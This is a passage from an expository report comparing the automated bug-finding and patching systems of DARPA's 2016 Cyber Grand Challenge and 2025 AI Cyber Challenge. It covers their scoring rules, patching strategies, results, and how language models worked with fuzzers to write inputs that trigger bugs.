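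Some bugs leak data without causing a crash. For example, a program might read past the end of a buffer and print whatever is stored there. Mechanical Phish used Colorguard to find these leaks. Comparing the output with the secret bytes would not always reveal a leak, because many of the contest's programs scrambled the data before printing it. Colorguard therefore ran the program on a fixed input and treated only the secret area of memory as unknown. This produced a formula for the output, and the solver checked whether someone could calculate four consecutive secret bytes from the output.

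Colorguard was too slow to check every input, so it checked only those that AFL had kept. Some programs used the secret area as a source of random numbers, which produced huge formulas, so Colorguard ignored any expression that involved more than 13 secret bytes. The team chose that limit somewhat arbitrarily, but it was high enough to catch every leak in their examples and low enough to keep the checks fast.

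### What the machines chose for themselves

Both machines used the results of one run to select what to try next, rather than following a set list of inputs or paths. Their designers supplied the rules for using those results.

| Decision | What depended on the run | What the designers had set |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs to keep (AFL) | Which inputs reached new code | What counted as new |
| When to call the solver (Driller) | When fuzzing got stuck | How many failed mutations counted as stuck |
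| Which path to explore next (Mayhem, 2012 version) | Which path ranked highest | The ranking rules |
| How to exploit a crash (Rex) | Which technique worked | The types of crash and the techniques to try |
| Which leaks to pursue (Colorguard) | Which outputs revealed secret bytes | The limit of 13 bytes |

Separate components decided which programs received computing time and which PoVs to submit. During analysis, the systems could largely select their own next step, but people had set almost all of their goals. Brumley writes that a machine looks only for the kinds of vulnerability people have programmed it to find. A person may invent a new kind of attack, such as inferring a secret from how long a program takes to reply.

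That was enough to exploit 15 programs, but Shoshitaishvili and colleagues think it also helps explain why Mechanical Phish did not exploit more. They also blame a good number of programming errors, but believe that automatic exploitation needs more than a "bag of techniques". A human attacker often uses other functions of the program to arrange its memory before triggering the bug. Mechanical Phish could not go back from a crash and add these steps, so it relied on AFL happening to find an input that already included them.

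Mechanical Phish could not set itself a subgoal, which is one of the five tests of autonomy. This limitation is the best evidence from the 2016 systems that more autonomy would have helped, although it rests on the designers' judgement and not on an experiment. A planner with fixed preparatory steps might also have been enough.

Soon after the Cyber Grand Challenge, Shellphish also played in that year's human contest at DEF CON, where Mechanical Phish used its human teammates' interactions with the target programs as seeds. These seeds often took it deep into a program, to flaws it could not have found alone. By building on them, it produced more than half of the vulnerabilities that the combined team found.

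## Why could leaving a bug unpatched score better in 2016?

In the 2016 final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a team lost points for every patch but lost points for a bug only if an opponent exploited it, so leaving a bug unpatched could score better. These rules explain most of the final result. Mechanical Phish exploited more programs than any other machine and had the fewest of its own programs exploited, but it finished third. The winner, Mayhem, patched only 10 of the 82 programs and achieved almost nothing in the second half.

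### The formula

In each round, a machine earned points for every program in play:

points = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

- Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured how well and how fast the machine's copy of the program still worked.
- Security was 2 if no opponent's PoV worked against that copy during the round, and 1 if any did.
- Evaluation started at 1 and rose by a sixth for each of the six opponents whose copy the machine exploited, up to 2.

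A machine that left a program unpatched earned about 200 of a possible 400 points a round, or 100 if somebody exploited the program. After a machine submitted a patch, it earned nothing from that program for one round.

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), who designed the scoring, explain these choices in *House Rules*. They multiplied the three terms so that no machine could win by doing only one thing well. They included availability because the most secure program is one that does nothing. Availability was the lower of two scores, one for the share of tests the program passed and one for performance. The performance score depended on the largest of the program's increases in memory, processor time, elapsed time and file size, with the file-size increase counted at a quarter of its value. The first 5 per cent of overhead carried no penalty. The zero round gave opponents time to study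 the patch and imitated real services, whose owners rarely tolerate downtime.

Leaving a bug unpatched was much safer in the final than in the qualifying event, because attacks now came only from the other six machines. In the qualifying event, the organisers ran their own attacks against every program, and a machine that stopped none of them scored zero for that program. They dropped these attacks for the final because they expected the teams to keep changing their programs and the prepared attacks to stop working.

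### When a patch pays

Suppose a machine has no exploit of its own for a program, so evaluation stays at 1. Let q be the chance that an opponent exploits the unpatched program in any given round, let a be the availability after patching, and let n be the number of rounds left once the patch is live. Assume the patch stops every attack.

The unpatched program earns 200 − 100q points a round on average, and the patched one earns 200a. The difference between them is what the patch gains in each remaining round, while the zero round costs 200 − 100q. Patching therefore pays if

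n(200a − 200 + 100q) > 200 − 100q

If a patch has no side effects (a = 1), the chance of attack is 10 per cent and 20 rounds are left, the patch gains 10 points a round, or 200 in all, but loses 190. The net gain is 10 points on a program that would have earned about 4,000 without the patch.

If the same patch lowers availability to 0.95, the gain per round is 190 − 200 + 10, which is zero. The machine then never regains the points it lost in the zero round, however long the program stays in play. In general, a patch gains nothing unless q is greater than 2(1 − a). But if an opponent exploits the program in every round, a patch with no side effects puts the machine ahead after two rounds.

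DARPA's published data imply that a program stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average. A machine that patched early might have had 14 rounds left, and even a perfect patch would then have scored better than no patch only if the chance of attack was above 13 per cent.

The actual chance was rarely near that figure. Price and colleagues report that the machines exploited only 20 of the 82 programs. For each of those 20, at least one machine's PoV worked in about 13 rounds, so an unpatched copy was in danger most of the time. Patching any of the other 62 could only lose points. A machine that could predict which programs would be exploited would have patched only those 20.

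### Shellphish's four strategies

Team Shellphish considered four strategies before the final and later estimated what some of them would have scored.

| Strategy | Argument for it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Never patch | No downtime and no broken programs | 267,065 (estimate) |
| Patch when exploited | Pays for a patch only where there is an attack to stop | No estimate |
| Patch after attacking | Opponents may copy a PoV once they have seen it | 271,506 (estimate) |
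| Always patch | Best if opponents will exploit most programs | 254,452 (actual) |

Beforehand, the team thought the second strategy was best but did not know how to carry it out. The referee reported program crashes, but a crash did not necessarily mean that an attack had succeeded. Replaying the recorded traffic to find out was also difficult because many programs behaved in complicated ways.

The team chose to patch everything because it assumed that opponents would exploit about 70 per cent of the programs in the final, but the actual share was 24 per cent. The team based its assumption on the qualifying event, where the machines had crashed about 70 per cent of the programs, and on DARPA's samples, of which Mechanical Phish was exploiting a similar share.

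Mechanical Phish patched each program in its second round, unless it had an exploit ready, in which case it waited one round so that the exploit could run first. If the patched program then scored below a threshold, which the team had guessed at about 85 per cent, Mechanical Phish restored the original and never patched it again. That threshold was lenient, because at 85 per cent availability a patch improves the expected score only if the chance of attack is above 30 per cent a round. Restoring the original also meant another round with a score of zero.

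The patches were also worse than expected. In tests before the final, fewer than 2 per cent broke a program or slowed it too much, so the team stopped checking for these problems. In the final, Mechanical Phish had to withdraw 17 of its 78 patches. It lost about 17,000 points to downtime alone. The team estimated that its attacks would have added only about 11,400 points to the score it would have earned by never patching.

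In one particularly damaging incident, Mechanical Phish patched a program in round 39, after which the measured performance of all its other patched programs fell sharply, and it withdrew all of those patches. Over the next three rounds it earned about 4,900 points less than a machine that did nothing. Price and colleagues describe the same mistake in a machine they do not name, and trace it to one program that was using up the processor it shared with the others.

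The estimate that Mechanical Phish would have won by patching after attacking is uncertain. The margin over Mayhem is only about half a per cent, and the calculation leaves the other teams' scores unchanged, although opponents would have earned extra points from any additional successful attacks on Mechanical Phish. The referee's measurements also varied by more than this margin. Even in a program's first round, before anyone could have patched it, average availability differed by 1.6 percentage points between the luckiest team and the unluckiest, Shellphish. The case that Mechanical Phish patched too much is stronger, since never patching would have gained it about 12,600 points.

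### A machine that did nothing

Team Shellphish gives the full scores, along with how many programs each machine exploited and how many of its own programs its opponents exploited.

| Machine | Team | Score | Programs it exploited | Own programs exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
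| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | Disekt | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

An independent reanalysis of DARPA's data estimated what a machine would have scored if it had connected and then done nothing. It gave this machine 200 points for each program in each round, or 100 if any PoV for that program had worked against any competitor. The total was 258,500, enough for third place and the $750,000 prize.

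The calculation relies on the organisers' scores for each round without a full audit of how they arrived at them. It may also miss some attacks, because a PoV submitted after all the opponents had patched the program would have failed against them but might have worked against a machine that never patched.

Team Shellphish made the harsher assumption that once a PoV had worked against anyone, the idle machine would lose points on that program for as long as the program stayed in play. It still came third, with 255,678 points. The team doubts that patches hid many working attacks, because Mayhem patched so few programs.

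Patching could still help a machine's score. Based on the same data, a machine that never attacked but gave every program a perfect patch as early as the rules allowed would have scored an estimated 264,000 to 268,000, ahead of Xandra. Real patches, however, slowed programs down, broke some of them and did not stop every attack.

### How Mayhem won after it stalled

Mayhem led for most of the contest, according to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, but it became too slow at receiving the referee's data and stalled. Its last successful attack came in round 49, and it was inactive for roughly the last 30 rounds.

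By then Mayhem had built most of its lead. DARPA's data show that it earned about 145,000 points in the first 50 rounds, compared with 135,500 for Xandra and 133,200 for the imaginary idle machine. In the last 46 rounds, Mayhem earned 125,028 points and the idle machine would have earned 125,300. Five of the six machines that were still working did worse than the idle machine would have. Only Xandra did better, and it gained just 1,500 points on Mayhem. The original programs worked without any attention, so Mayhem kept collecting points for them while its rivals lost points by deploying new patches.

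Mayhem had also been reluctant to patch while it was working. Brumley explains that if a patch added more than 5 per cent overhead, running the original program with its bug might be better unless an attack seemed likely. In ForAllSecure's *Open Source Security Podcast EP. 151* (2019), he calls this one of the reasons Mayhem did so well, and says DARPA set out to reward systems that could "beat the attacker, not be the most secure system".

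It is hard to say how much the rule contributed. A stalled machine cannot submit patches, so the total of 10 reflects the crash as well as the rule. Mayhem was also strong in attack, exploiting 10 programs by round 49 to Mechanical Phish's six. Leaving bugs in place did hurt Mayhem, since opponents exploited its programs more often than those of most of its rivals.

Xandra gained its points differently. GrammaTech, which helped build the machine, says in *The Cyber Grand Challenge* that Xandra found exploits quickly when it found them at all. Speed mattered because a PoV could score again in every round. Xandra exploited only four programs but made 214 successful attacks on them, while Mayhem exploited 11 programs and made 187.

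### Could a machine have worked out the strategy?

People had devised all of these strategies before the contest began. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) argues that this reliance on people was becoming a bottleneck, because machines could now find, exploit and patch bugs but people still had to decide what to do with them. Brumley and several members of Shellphish co-wrote the paper, so the teams behind both Mayhem and Mechanical Phish were represented.

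Their model has two players and a single flaw. A player who knows about the flaw can attack, release a patch or save the flaw for later. Attacking and patching can both help an opponent, who may copy an attack it detects or work out the flaw by studying a patch. The model describes each player by how likely it is to find the flaw, how likely it is to copy an attack, how fast it patches, how long it takes to turn a patch into an exploit and how much it gains from attacking.

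Neither player can see whether the other knows about the flaw. This usually makes the problem intractable, because each player has to guess what the other believes, what the other thinks it believes, and so on. Bao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that both players' skills are public, so each can calculate how likely the other is to know. A program then works backwards from the last round to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing only its own. This takes seconds, so a machine could do it during a contest.

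Earlier models let each player choose only once between attacking and disclosing the flaw, and in one of them at least one player should always attack. Bao and colleagues modeled several rounds and found cases where neither player should attack. In another case, a player's best plan was to release a patch and attack two rounds later. That player had more to lose than its opponent, and the opponent would probably have copied an early attack, but the player could finish patching first.

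To apply the model to the 2016 final, the researchers treated each program as a separate game and Mechanical Phish's six opponents as one player. They estimated everyone's abilities from the first 15 rounds and used the model to choose Mechanical Phish's actions. The revised machine scored 268,543, which would have put it second. In a separate test, they estimated abilities from the first 80 rounds and applied the model to the last rounds. It improved the result on five of 11 programs and did no worse on the others. Part of the gain came from withdrawing patches once it was clear how much they lowered the score.

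These results assume that opponents would have acted just as they did in the real contest. The model also leaves out limits on computing power, although a real machine may not be able to work on an exploit and a patch at the same time.

### A goal or a rule?

Brumley says in the podcast that "Humans made zero decisions" while Mayhem was playing. During those ten hours, Mayhem applied a policy its makers had chosen, estimating whether an attack was likely and comparing the drawbacks of different patches.

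The machines' mistakes show how little they could do beyond such rules. A system that pursued points in any general sense would probably have detected that these mistakes were losing them. Mechanical Phish's policy was based on opponents exploiting about 70 per cent of the programs, and its patching rule gave it no way to revise that figure during the contest. Price and colleagues describe a machine that left patched programs in play even when the referee reported that their availability was zero. At the last minute, its makers had removed the code that should have responded to such reports. Another machine guessed the secret bytes at random when it had no working PoV, but at least twice it substituted one of these guesses for a working PoV.

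People had also thought of the tactics that looked cunning. One team wrote PoVs that scored and then entered an endless loop, which used up the opponent's processor time. Another added a decoy bug to most of its patched programs. The bug was easy to find but impossible to reach on the contest's hardware, and several opponents wasted attacks on it. Mayhem's makers had planned to hide an attack in their patches to take over any rival machine that tried to analyse them. They removed it the day before the final, after DARPA clarified that the rules did not allow it.

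By the five tests of autonomy, the game-theoretic version of Mechanical Phish would have had more control over its next step, because it could update its estimates and change its strategy. It would still have had the same goal and a short list of permitted actions. It scored about 3,000 points less than Shellphish's estimate for the simple rule of patching after attacking. But the team chose that rule knowing how the contest had turned out, while the model relied on what a machine could have learned in the first 15 rounds.

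## What did the AI Cyber Challenge ask for, and how well did the systems do?

In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a working patch could lose a system points because the program went offline for a round. For the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA made a working patch worth three times as much as a proof of vulnerability (PoV). The systems also no longer attacked one another, so they didn't have to predict what opponents would do. Each one received the same software, worked on it separately and sent its findings to the organisers.

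### Real projects with planted flaws

The 2025 final used 24 open-source projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. They included curl, which transfers data over the internet, Wireshark, which displays network traffic, and PDFBox, a library for handling PDF files. Zhang and colleagues report that the smallest had 16,000 lines of code and the largest, Wireshark, had 4.9 million. The organisers took the projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, and added a few that it did not yet cover. Every project therefore came with at least one harness, and one had 55. The systems did not need to write their own, whereas people had to write them when Trail of Bits adapted Linux software for Cyberdyne.

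The organisers built 48 scored challenges from these projects. Sixteen covered a whole project and 32 covered a change to one. Some projects were used more than once, such as Wireshark, which was in seven challenges. Five more challenges had no harness and did not count towards the score.

The 63 planted flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java, included memory errors, command injection and path traversal, which makes a program use files outside its intended folder. The organisers modelled most of them on past flaws but wrote them by hand, because a language model's training data might have included published flaws and their fixes. Several challenges contained no planted flaw and tested only whether the systems could find zero-days. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) forbade systems to compare a challenge with its project's public version, which would have revealed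 where flaws had been planted.

A flaw counted only if an input sent through a harness could crash the program. The PoV consisted of that input, the name of the harness and the build settings. This was an easier standard than in the 2016 final, where a PoV had to take control of two registers or read four secret bytes. The 2025 results are therefore weak evidence of whether an attacker could have exploited the flaws.

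The teams rehearsed in three unscored rounds between April and June 2025, on a separate set of challenges. In the scored round, which DARPA scheduled for 26 June, the organisers released challenges in seven phases over 142.7 hours. A system had 12 hours for a whole project and six for a change, and usually had several challenges open at once.

### Four tasks from a developer's week

The organisers modelled each task on a situation in ordinary software development. The full scan, for example, represented the release of a new version, when developers might want all of the code checked. The system had to find and fix flaws anywhere in the code that a harness could reach.

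Developers also review individual changes before or after adding them to a project. In a delta scan, the system received the project and a proposed change, and only flaws that the change introduced or exposed counted. The faulty code could be older than the change. In DARPA's example, a change to a configuration setting switches on code with an existing flaw. The changes with planted flaws ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines. Some changes without planted flaws were much longer, and one exceeded a million lines.

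The third task was to judge alerts from static analysis, which often raises false alarms. During the final, the organisers sent out 13 alerts, eight true and five false, in SARIF, a standard file format for such reports. An alert might flag a buffer overflow in a particular stretch of code, but it came without a PoV. The system had to label each alert correct or incorrect and give a reason.

Finally, a system could bundle a PoV, a patch and an alert for the same flaw. A maintainer would then have one report and would not have to work out which patch belonged to which crash.

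### What a finding was worth

A system's score on each challenge was

points = accuracy × (PoVs + patches + alert judgements + bundles)

A PoV was worth 2 points, a patch 6 and a correct judgement of an alert 1. The organisers multiplied each by a time factor:

time factor = 0.5 + remaining time / (2 × total time)

This fell steadily from 1 at the start of the challenge to 0.5 at the deadline. For an alert, the clock started when the organisers sent it. A bundle earned

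bundle = 0.5 × (PoV points + patch points) + b

where b was 0 without an alert, 1 for an alert and a PoV, 2 for an alert and a patch, and 3 for all three. If any of the links was wrong, the system lost points for the bundle instead of gaining them. The accuracy multiplier was

accuracy = 1 − (1 − r)^4

where r was the share of the system's submissions on that challenge that were accurate.

Suppose a system has 12 hours and submits a PoV and a working patch after three. The time factor is 0.5 + 9/24, or 0.875, so the PoV earns 1.75 points and the patch 5.25. Bundling them correctly adds half their total, or 3.5 points, bringing the score to 10.5. All three submissions were accurate, so the multiplier is 1.

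If the patch had failed to stop the crash, it would have earned nothing. The bundle would also have been wrong, which would have subtracted about 0.88 points, half the value of the PoV. With only one accurate submission out of three, the multiplier would have fallen to 0.80, for a total of about 0.7 points.

To count as working, a patch had to pass the project's functional tests and stop every crashing input that any team or the organisers had supplied for that flaw. It did not need a PoV from the same system. The 2024 semifinal had required one, which disadvantaged systems that were better at patching than at finding flaws.

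Some failures did not affect accuracy. Duplicate PoVs were harmless because extra crashing inputs helped test the patches. A patch that failed the functional tests earned nothing but carried no penalty, since human developers also revise patches when automatic tests fail. Duplicate patches, however, counted as inaccurate.

DARPA wanted the multiplier to discourage brute-force guessing, but the penalty for a wrong submission was small if a system had already made some accurate ones. If the system with 10.5 points submitted one more patch and it was wrong, r would fall to 0.75 and the system would lose only 0.04 points. If the patch fixed a second flaw, it would earn at least 3 points even at the deadline. A last-minute patch was therefore worth submitting if it had even a 2 per cent chance of working, although a maintainer would be unlikely to welcome patches of that quality. Long runs of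 wrong guesses carried a much larger penalty. The same system would have lost about 3.3 points for nine wrong patches and about 6.9 for 27.

### The final scores

Zhang and colleagues give the full results. The column for inaccuracy shows points that the other columns already leave out.

| Team | System | PoVs | Patches | Alerts | Bundles | Lost to inaccuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
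| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | RoboDuck | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
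| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

Atlantis scored nearly 80 per cent more than Buttercup and led in everything except alerts. A system that solved every planted flaw as soon as each challenge arrived would have scored about 790 points. Atlantis earned roughly half that, and some of its points may have come from zero-days.

Bundles were worth more points than the organisers' list of tasks might suggest. Atlantis scored more from them than Artiphishell scored in the whole contest. They required little extra reasoning, because every system normally made a patch from a PoV, so the two were already matched. The teams got 91 of 99 bundles right, and seven of the eight failures were due to a patch that did not work. In effect, the bundle rule rewarded good patches a second time, raising the maximum score for a patch from 6 points to 9 and for a PoV from 2 to 3.

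Teams earned only about 3 per cent of all points from alerts. Atlantis, Buttercup and FuzzingBrain accepted alerts but never rejected them, so they could not score on the five false ones. Buttercup accepted an alert only when it matched a PoV, and answered just one. BugBuster, which relied mainly on a language model's judgement, got 10 of the 13 right and Artiphishell got nine, but a system that accepted every alert would have got eight.

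Buttercup placed second, ahead of RoboDuck, because of accuracy penalties. RoboDuck earned slightly more points for both PoVs and patches, but it lost 16.3 points, mostly for bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges. Without the accuracy penalties, it would have led Buttercup by about 227 points to 220. Buttercup's higher place is therefore poor evidence that set workflows find or fix more flaws than a more agentic design. It is better evidence that they made fewer wrong submissions, though Theori could perhaps have fixed this with a stricter check before submission.

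The ranking also doesn't compare the systems' technical ability very well. BugBuster came second for PoVs but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted patches. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to how reliably their systems kept running.

### Why the published totals differ

DARPA first announced that the final contained 70 planted flaws, of which the systems had found 54 (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent). Early reports used these percentages. Trail of Bits (2025) noted the day after the announcement that DARPA had not yet released all of the contest's data, so outsiders could not easily check the figures. After a further review, DARPA corrected the total to 63. The numbers of flaws found and patched did not change, so the percentages rose to 86 and 68.

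The corrected page still contains two small errors. It gives 68 per cent as the share patched "of the vulnerabilities identified", but 43 of the 54 identified is 80 per cent, and 68 per cent is the share of all 63 vulnerabilities. It also refers to "63 challenges", although the 63 vulnerabilities were spread over 48 challenges.

These totals combine the results of all seven systems, so a flaw counts as found if any of them found it. A typical system did much worse. Every successful patch earned at least 3 points before penalties, so Buttercup, which came second, fixed at most 33 flaws, including any zero-days. The organisers also made some flaws easy for a fuzzer to find, including most of those in the network program shadowsocks, because they wanted those flaws to test patching. Users should therefore not expect the systems to find 86 per cent of the flaws in ordinary software.

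In the 2024 semifinal, the teams found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent. In the final a year later, the share found more than doubled and the share patched nearly tripled. The early systems did best on C, while the finalists did about equally well on C and Java. Better systems probably account for much of this gain, but the two events were quite different. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, only PoVs and patches counted in the semifinal. Teams also had to adapt their systems to each project and run them in a restricted environment. In the final, they managed their own cloud computing, and OSS-Fuzz gave every project a common format.

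The number of zero-days is less certain. DARPA announced 18, six in C and 12 in Java, with patches for 11 flaws. Zhang and colleagues, working from the contest's database, list 25 across 10 projects and report patches for 12 of them. A summary on the news site daily.dev gives 27 confirmed flaws. DARPA published its figure while flaws were still being reported to maintainers, which may explain why it is the lowest. The count also depends on which crashes are treated as the same flaw. The figure of 25 seems the most useful because Zhang and colleagues describe each flaw.

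All seven systems found at least one zero-day, even Lacrosse, which scored fewer than 10 points. The organisers had not planted these zero-days, so they are better evidence than the 54 planted flaws that the systems could find accidental ones. Few of the zero-days look dramatic. Two were buffer overflows, one in curl and one in Wireshark, and many of the others made a program run out of memory or stack space.

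DARPA's figure of 54 million lines of code analysed presumably includes each project once for every challenge built on it, since the 24 projects contain about 9.6 million lines in total. Counted this way, Wireshark's seven challenges alone would account for 34 million lines.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per "competition task". The seven teams spent about $355,000 on cloud computing and language models, according to Zhang and colleagues. That is about $1,060 for each team's attempt at each of the 48 challenges, so a "task" cannot mean a whole challenge. It is also about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws the teams found, although this includes the cost of several systems finding the same flaw. DARPA compares its $152 with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. But a bounty normally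 pays for a confirmed flaw, and the $152 is not the cost of a successful result, so the $6,600 is the fairer comparison.

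## Which parts of bug finding did language models do, and which did older tools do?

All seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge used language models and ran many copies of an ordinary fuzzer in parallel. In 2016, the best machines paired a fuzzer with symbolic execution to get past checks that the fuzzer could not pass by guessing. Zhang and colleagues found that by 2025 only Atlantis still did this. Several of the others used language models to help with such checks instead. Models also read source code and listed places that might contain a bug, but only an input that crashed the program counted as proof.

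| Job | What the model received | What it returned | What checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing seeds | The harness's source code and the code it calls | Usually a Python script that writes input files | The fuzzer, which keeps inputs that reach new code |
| Getting past blocked code | The code around the obstacle and a record of what had run | A script, or a grammar for the input format | The same record of what had run |
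| Listing suspected bugs | Source code, a recent change or a static-analysis report | A list of places, often ranked | Nothing, until an input triggered the bug |
| Writing triggering inputs | The harness, the suspect code and the result of the last attempt | Usually a Python script | The harness, with a sanitizer switched on |

### Seeds

Six of the seven systems used language models to write seeds. The model read the harness to work out what kind of input the harness accepts. In the earlier image example, a fuzzer would almost never produce the rare four-byte marker by chance, but a model can find the marker in the source code and write a file that begins with it.

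The systems usually had the model write a Python script to generate the file, rather than the file itself. This makes sense for binary formats, because a script can calculate the length fields and checksums that a model would have to get right itself if it wrote the file byte by byte.

Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* lists three such tasks in Buttercup. One produced the first seeds for a harness, another tried to run more of a chosen function, and a third looked for bugs directly. In each, the model used search tools to collect relevant code before writing anything, and the results went into the same collection as the fuzzers' own inputs. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, written from interviews with the teams before the results came out, explains that the firm wanted its fuzzers to reach their limit sooner because each challenge lasted only hours.

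Many seeds came from public fuzzing projects and GitHub rather than from models. Five teams had collected these seeds before the contest, and their systems then had to match them to unfamiliar harnesses. RoboDuck ranked the seeds by how much code each one caused to run, while other systems compared the harness's name or input format with those of known projects.

### Code that the fuzzer could not reach

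In *Branch Flipper*, a paper from Theori, Kim points out that random mutation can explore exponentially fewer paths as branches nest. If a mutated input had an even chance of passing each branch, only about one in a million would pass 20 in a row. Fuzzers that save partial progress do better, but all-or-nothing checks, such as a four-byte password, still stop them.

Four systems used models to get past such checks, but they chose where to work in different ways. Atlantis started from seeds that no longer led to new code. Buttercup and RoboDuck chose functions at the edge of the code that had already run, and Artiphishell used a model to choose.

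A script may produce only a few files, so some systems had models write something more general. In Artiphishell's Grammar Guy component, a model wrote a grammar, which is a set of rules for generating valid inputs such as web addresses or database queries. The fuzzer could generate a very large number of test inputs from the grammar written in one model call, and the model revised the grammar when parts of the program still had not run.

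Atlantis also had language models describe input formats for its fuzzers, but treated the descriptions as hints. Team Atlanta explains that a wrong hint slowed the search but did not make the results incorrect.

Artiphishell was the only system in which models changed what the fuzzer counted as progress. The models added annotations to the program that made the fuzzer track particular values. With the four-byte password, for example, an annotation could track how many bytes were correct, so the fuzzer could find them one at a time.

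Older methods still did some of this work. Atlantis and BugBuster used program analysis to steer their fuzzers towards risky code. Atlantis also used symbolic execution, with an adapted version of an existing tool for C and a new tool for Java. Team Atlanta had hoped standard tools would save time, but found that even the best needed a lot of work before they could handle large programs.

### Lists of suspected bugs

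Five systems had a separate stage for listing and filtering suspected bugs. Their lists came from language models, static analysis tools and catalogues of risky functions, such as those that run system commands. RoboDuck used Infer, a static analysis tool, to produce thousands of candidates, and models then removed the false alarms.

RoboDuck assessed each candidate bug using the probabilities a model assigned to its possible answers. This gives a measure of confidence from very little text, whereas asking for a full explanation of every candidate would be expensive. Lacrosse combined answers from models alone in a weighted vote, and Artiphishell's weighted vote also included static analysis tools.

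FuzzingBrain first used an ordinary program-analysis service to find which functions the harness could reach. This typically cut thousands of functions to a manageable number, which the models ranked by how likely each was to contain a flaw. In a delta scan, the system could skip most of this work because the proposed change already narrowed the search.

Mistakes at this stage are hard to detect. If a filter passes a false alarm, the system wastes some attempts on it, but if the filter rejects a real bug, the system may never examine that code again. Buttercup avoided the problem by skipping this stage and having its model look for suspicious code while writing inputs. Lacrosse made a list but used it only for patches.

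### Inputs that trigger the bug

*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how FuzzingBrain wrote its PoVs. For a delta scan, the basic method worked as follows.

1. The system sends a model the proposed change, the harness's source code and advice on the kinds of error to look for in that language.
2. The model returns a Python script that writes a file called x.bin, along with a short description of the bug.
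3. The system runs the script and passes x.bin to the harness. The harness does no fuzzing at this point. It runs the program once on that file, with a sanitizer switched on.
4. If the program crashes, the system records a PoV. If not, it sends the model part of the harness's output and a summary of which functions and branches ran, with a few lines of code around each.
5. The model tries again, up to five times. The system then moves on to the next of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

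Each strategy also had a time limit, 30 minutes by default. A more elaborate version asked the model for five files at each attempt and suggested a type of flaw, such as a buffer overflow. It gave the model up to 20 routes through the code from the harness to the changed functions, one at a time. If all of these failed, it made a last attempt with every route in one request.

The model had to understand the program and decide what to put in the file. The designers had already set the order of steps, the number of attempts and the stopping point. By the tests of autonomy, the model in this loop controlled little except the next input.

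The models in Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell first tried to write an input that reached the suspect code, then changed it to trigger the bug. They could use a debugger to pause the program and inspect its data. Theori calls RoboDuck the only finalist with a complete way of making PoVs without fuzzing or symbolic execution, though FuzzingBrain's loop seems to fit that description too.

Systems could use unreliable models here because the harness automatically rejected bad inputs. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. If the attempts were independent, five tries with each of five models would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The true figure would be lower because models often share the same misunderstanding, but a system could still gain a lot from repeated guesses. Team Atlanta similarly says that combining many techniques works only when there is a way to judge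 the results, which crashes and sanitizers provide in bug finding.

### How failed attempts helped

An input that failed to crash the program could still help a fuzzer. In the image example, a model might write a file with the right marker but a title length of 60, which fits in the buffer. A fuzzer that started from this file would only have to change the length.

All five systems that used models to write inputs meant to trigger bugs passed the results to their fuzzers. FuzzingBrain put its failed attempts in a folder shared with libFuzzer, a standard fuzzer for C programs. Its strategies filled the folder so quickly that FuzzingBrain deleted each file after 10 minutes.

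Fewer systems used fuzzers' results to guide the models that wrote PoVs, but Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell did. The fuzzers could show which code had already run, or supply an input that reached the suspect code without triggering the bug. A model could then work on the remaining step.

### BugBuster and FuzzingBrain

BugBuster put most of its effort into conventional fuzzing and used models only for supporting tasks in bug finding, such as writing seeds. It combined several fuzzers and, according to Trail of Bits, used reinforcement learning to schedule them. It also identified which parts of a program could affect a risky operation and tracked the fuzzer's progress only there, which reduced the effort spent on irrelevant code.

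FuzzingBrain took nearly the opposite approach. For conventional fuzzing, it ran parallel copies of the standard fuzzers, without improving them or collecting seeds before the contest. Trail of Bits estimated from the interviews that models wrote about 90 per cent of FuzzingBrain's PoVs.

In *ATLANTIS*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) credit BugBuster with finding 41 vulnerabilities and FuzzingBrain with finding 28. FuzzingBrain's total includes six zero-days, which were not planted.

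BugBuster's advantage came entirely from C. It earned 49.1 points for PoVs in C and 21.1 in Java, while FuzzingBrain earned 22.6 in C and 29.7 in Java. RoboDuck, which also relied heavily on models, earned 22.7 in C and 31.6 in Java, the highest Java score of any team.

The Java scores allow a fairer comparison than the C scores because the organisers released almost all of the Java flaws in the first two phases, when most systems were still running. Many of the C flaws came later, after RoboDuck had stopped. Even so, the pattern suggests that conventional fuzzing worked well on the contest's C programs and that language models helped more with Java.

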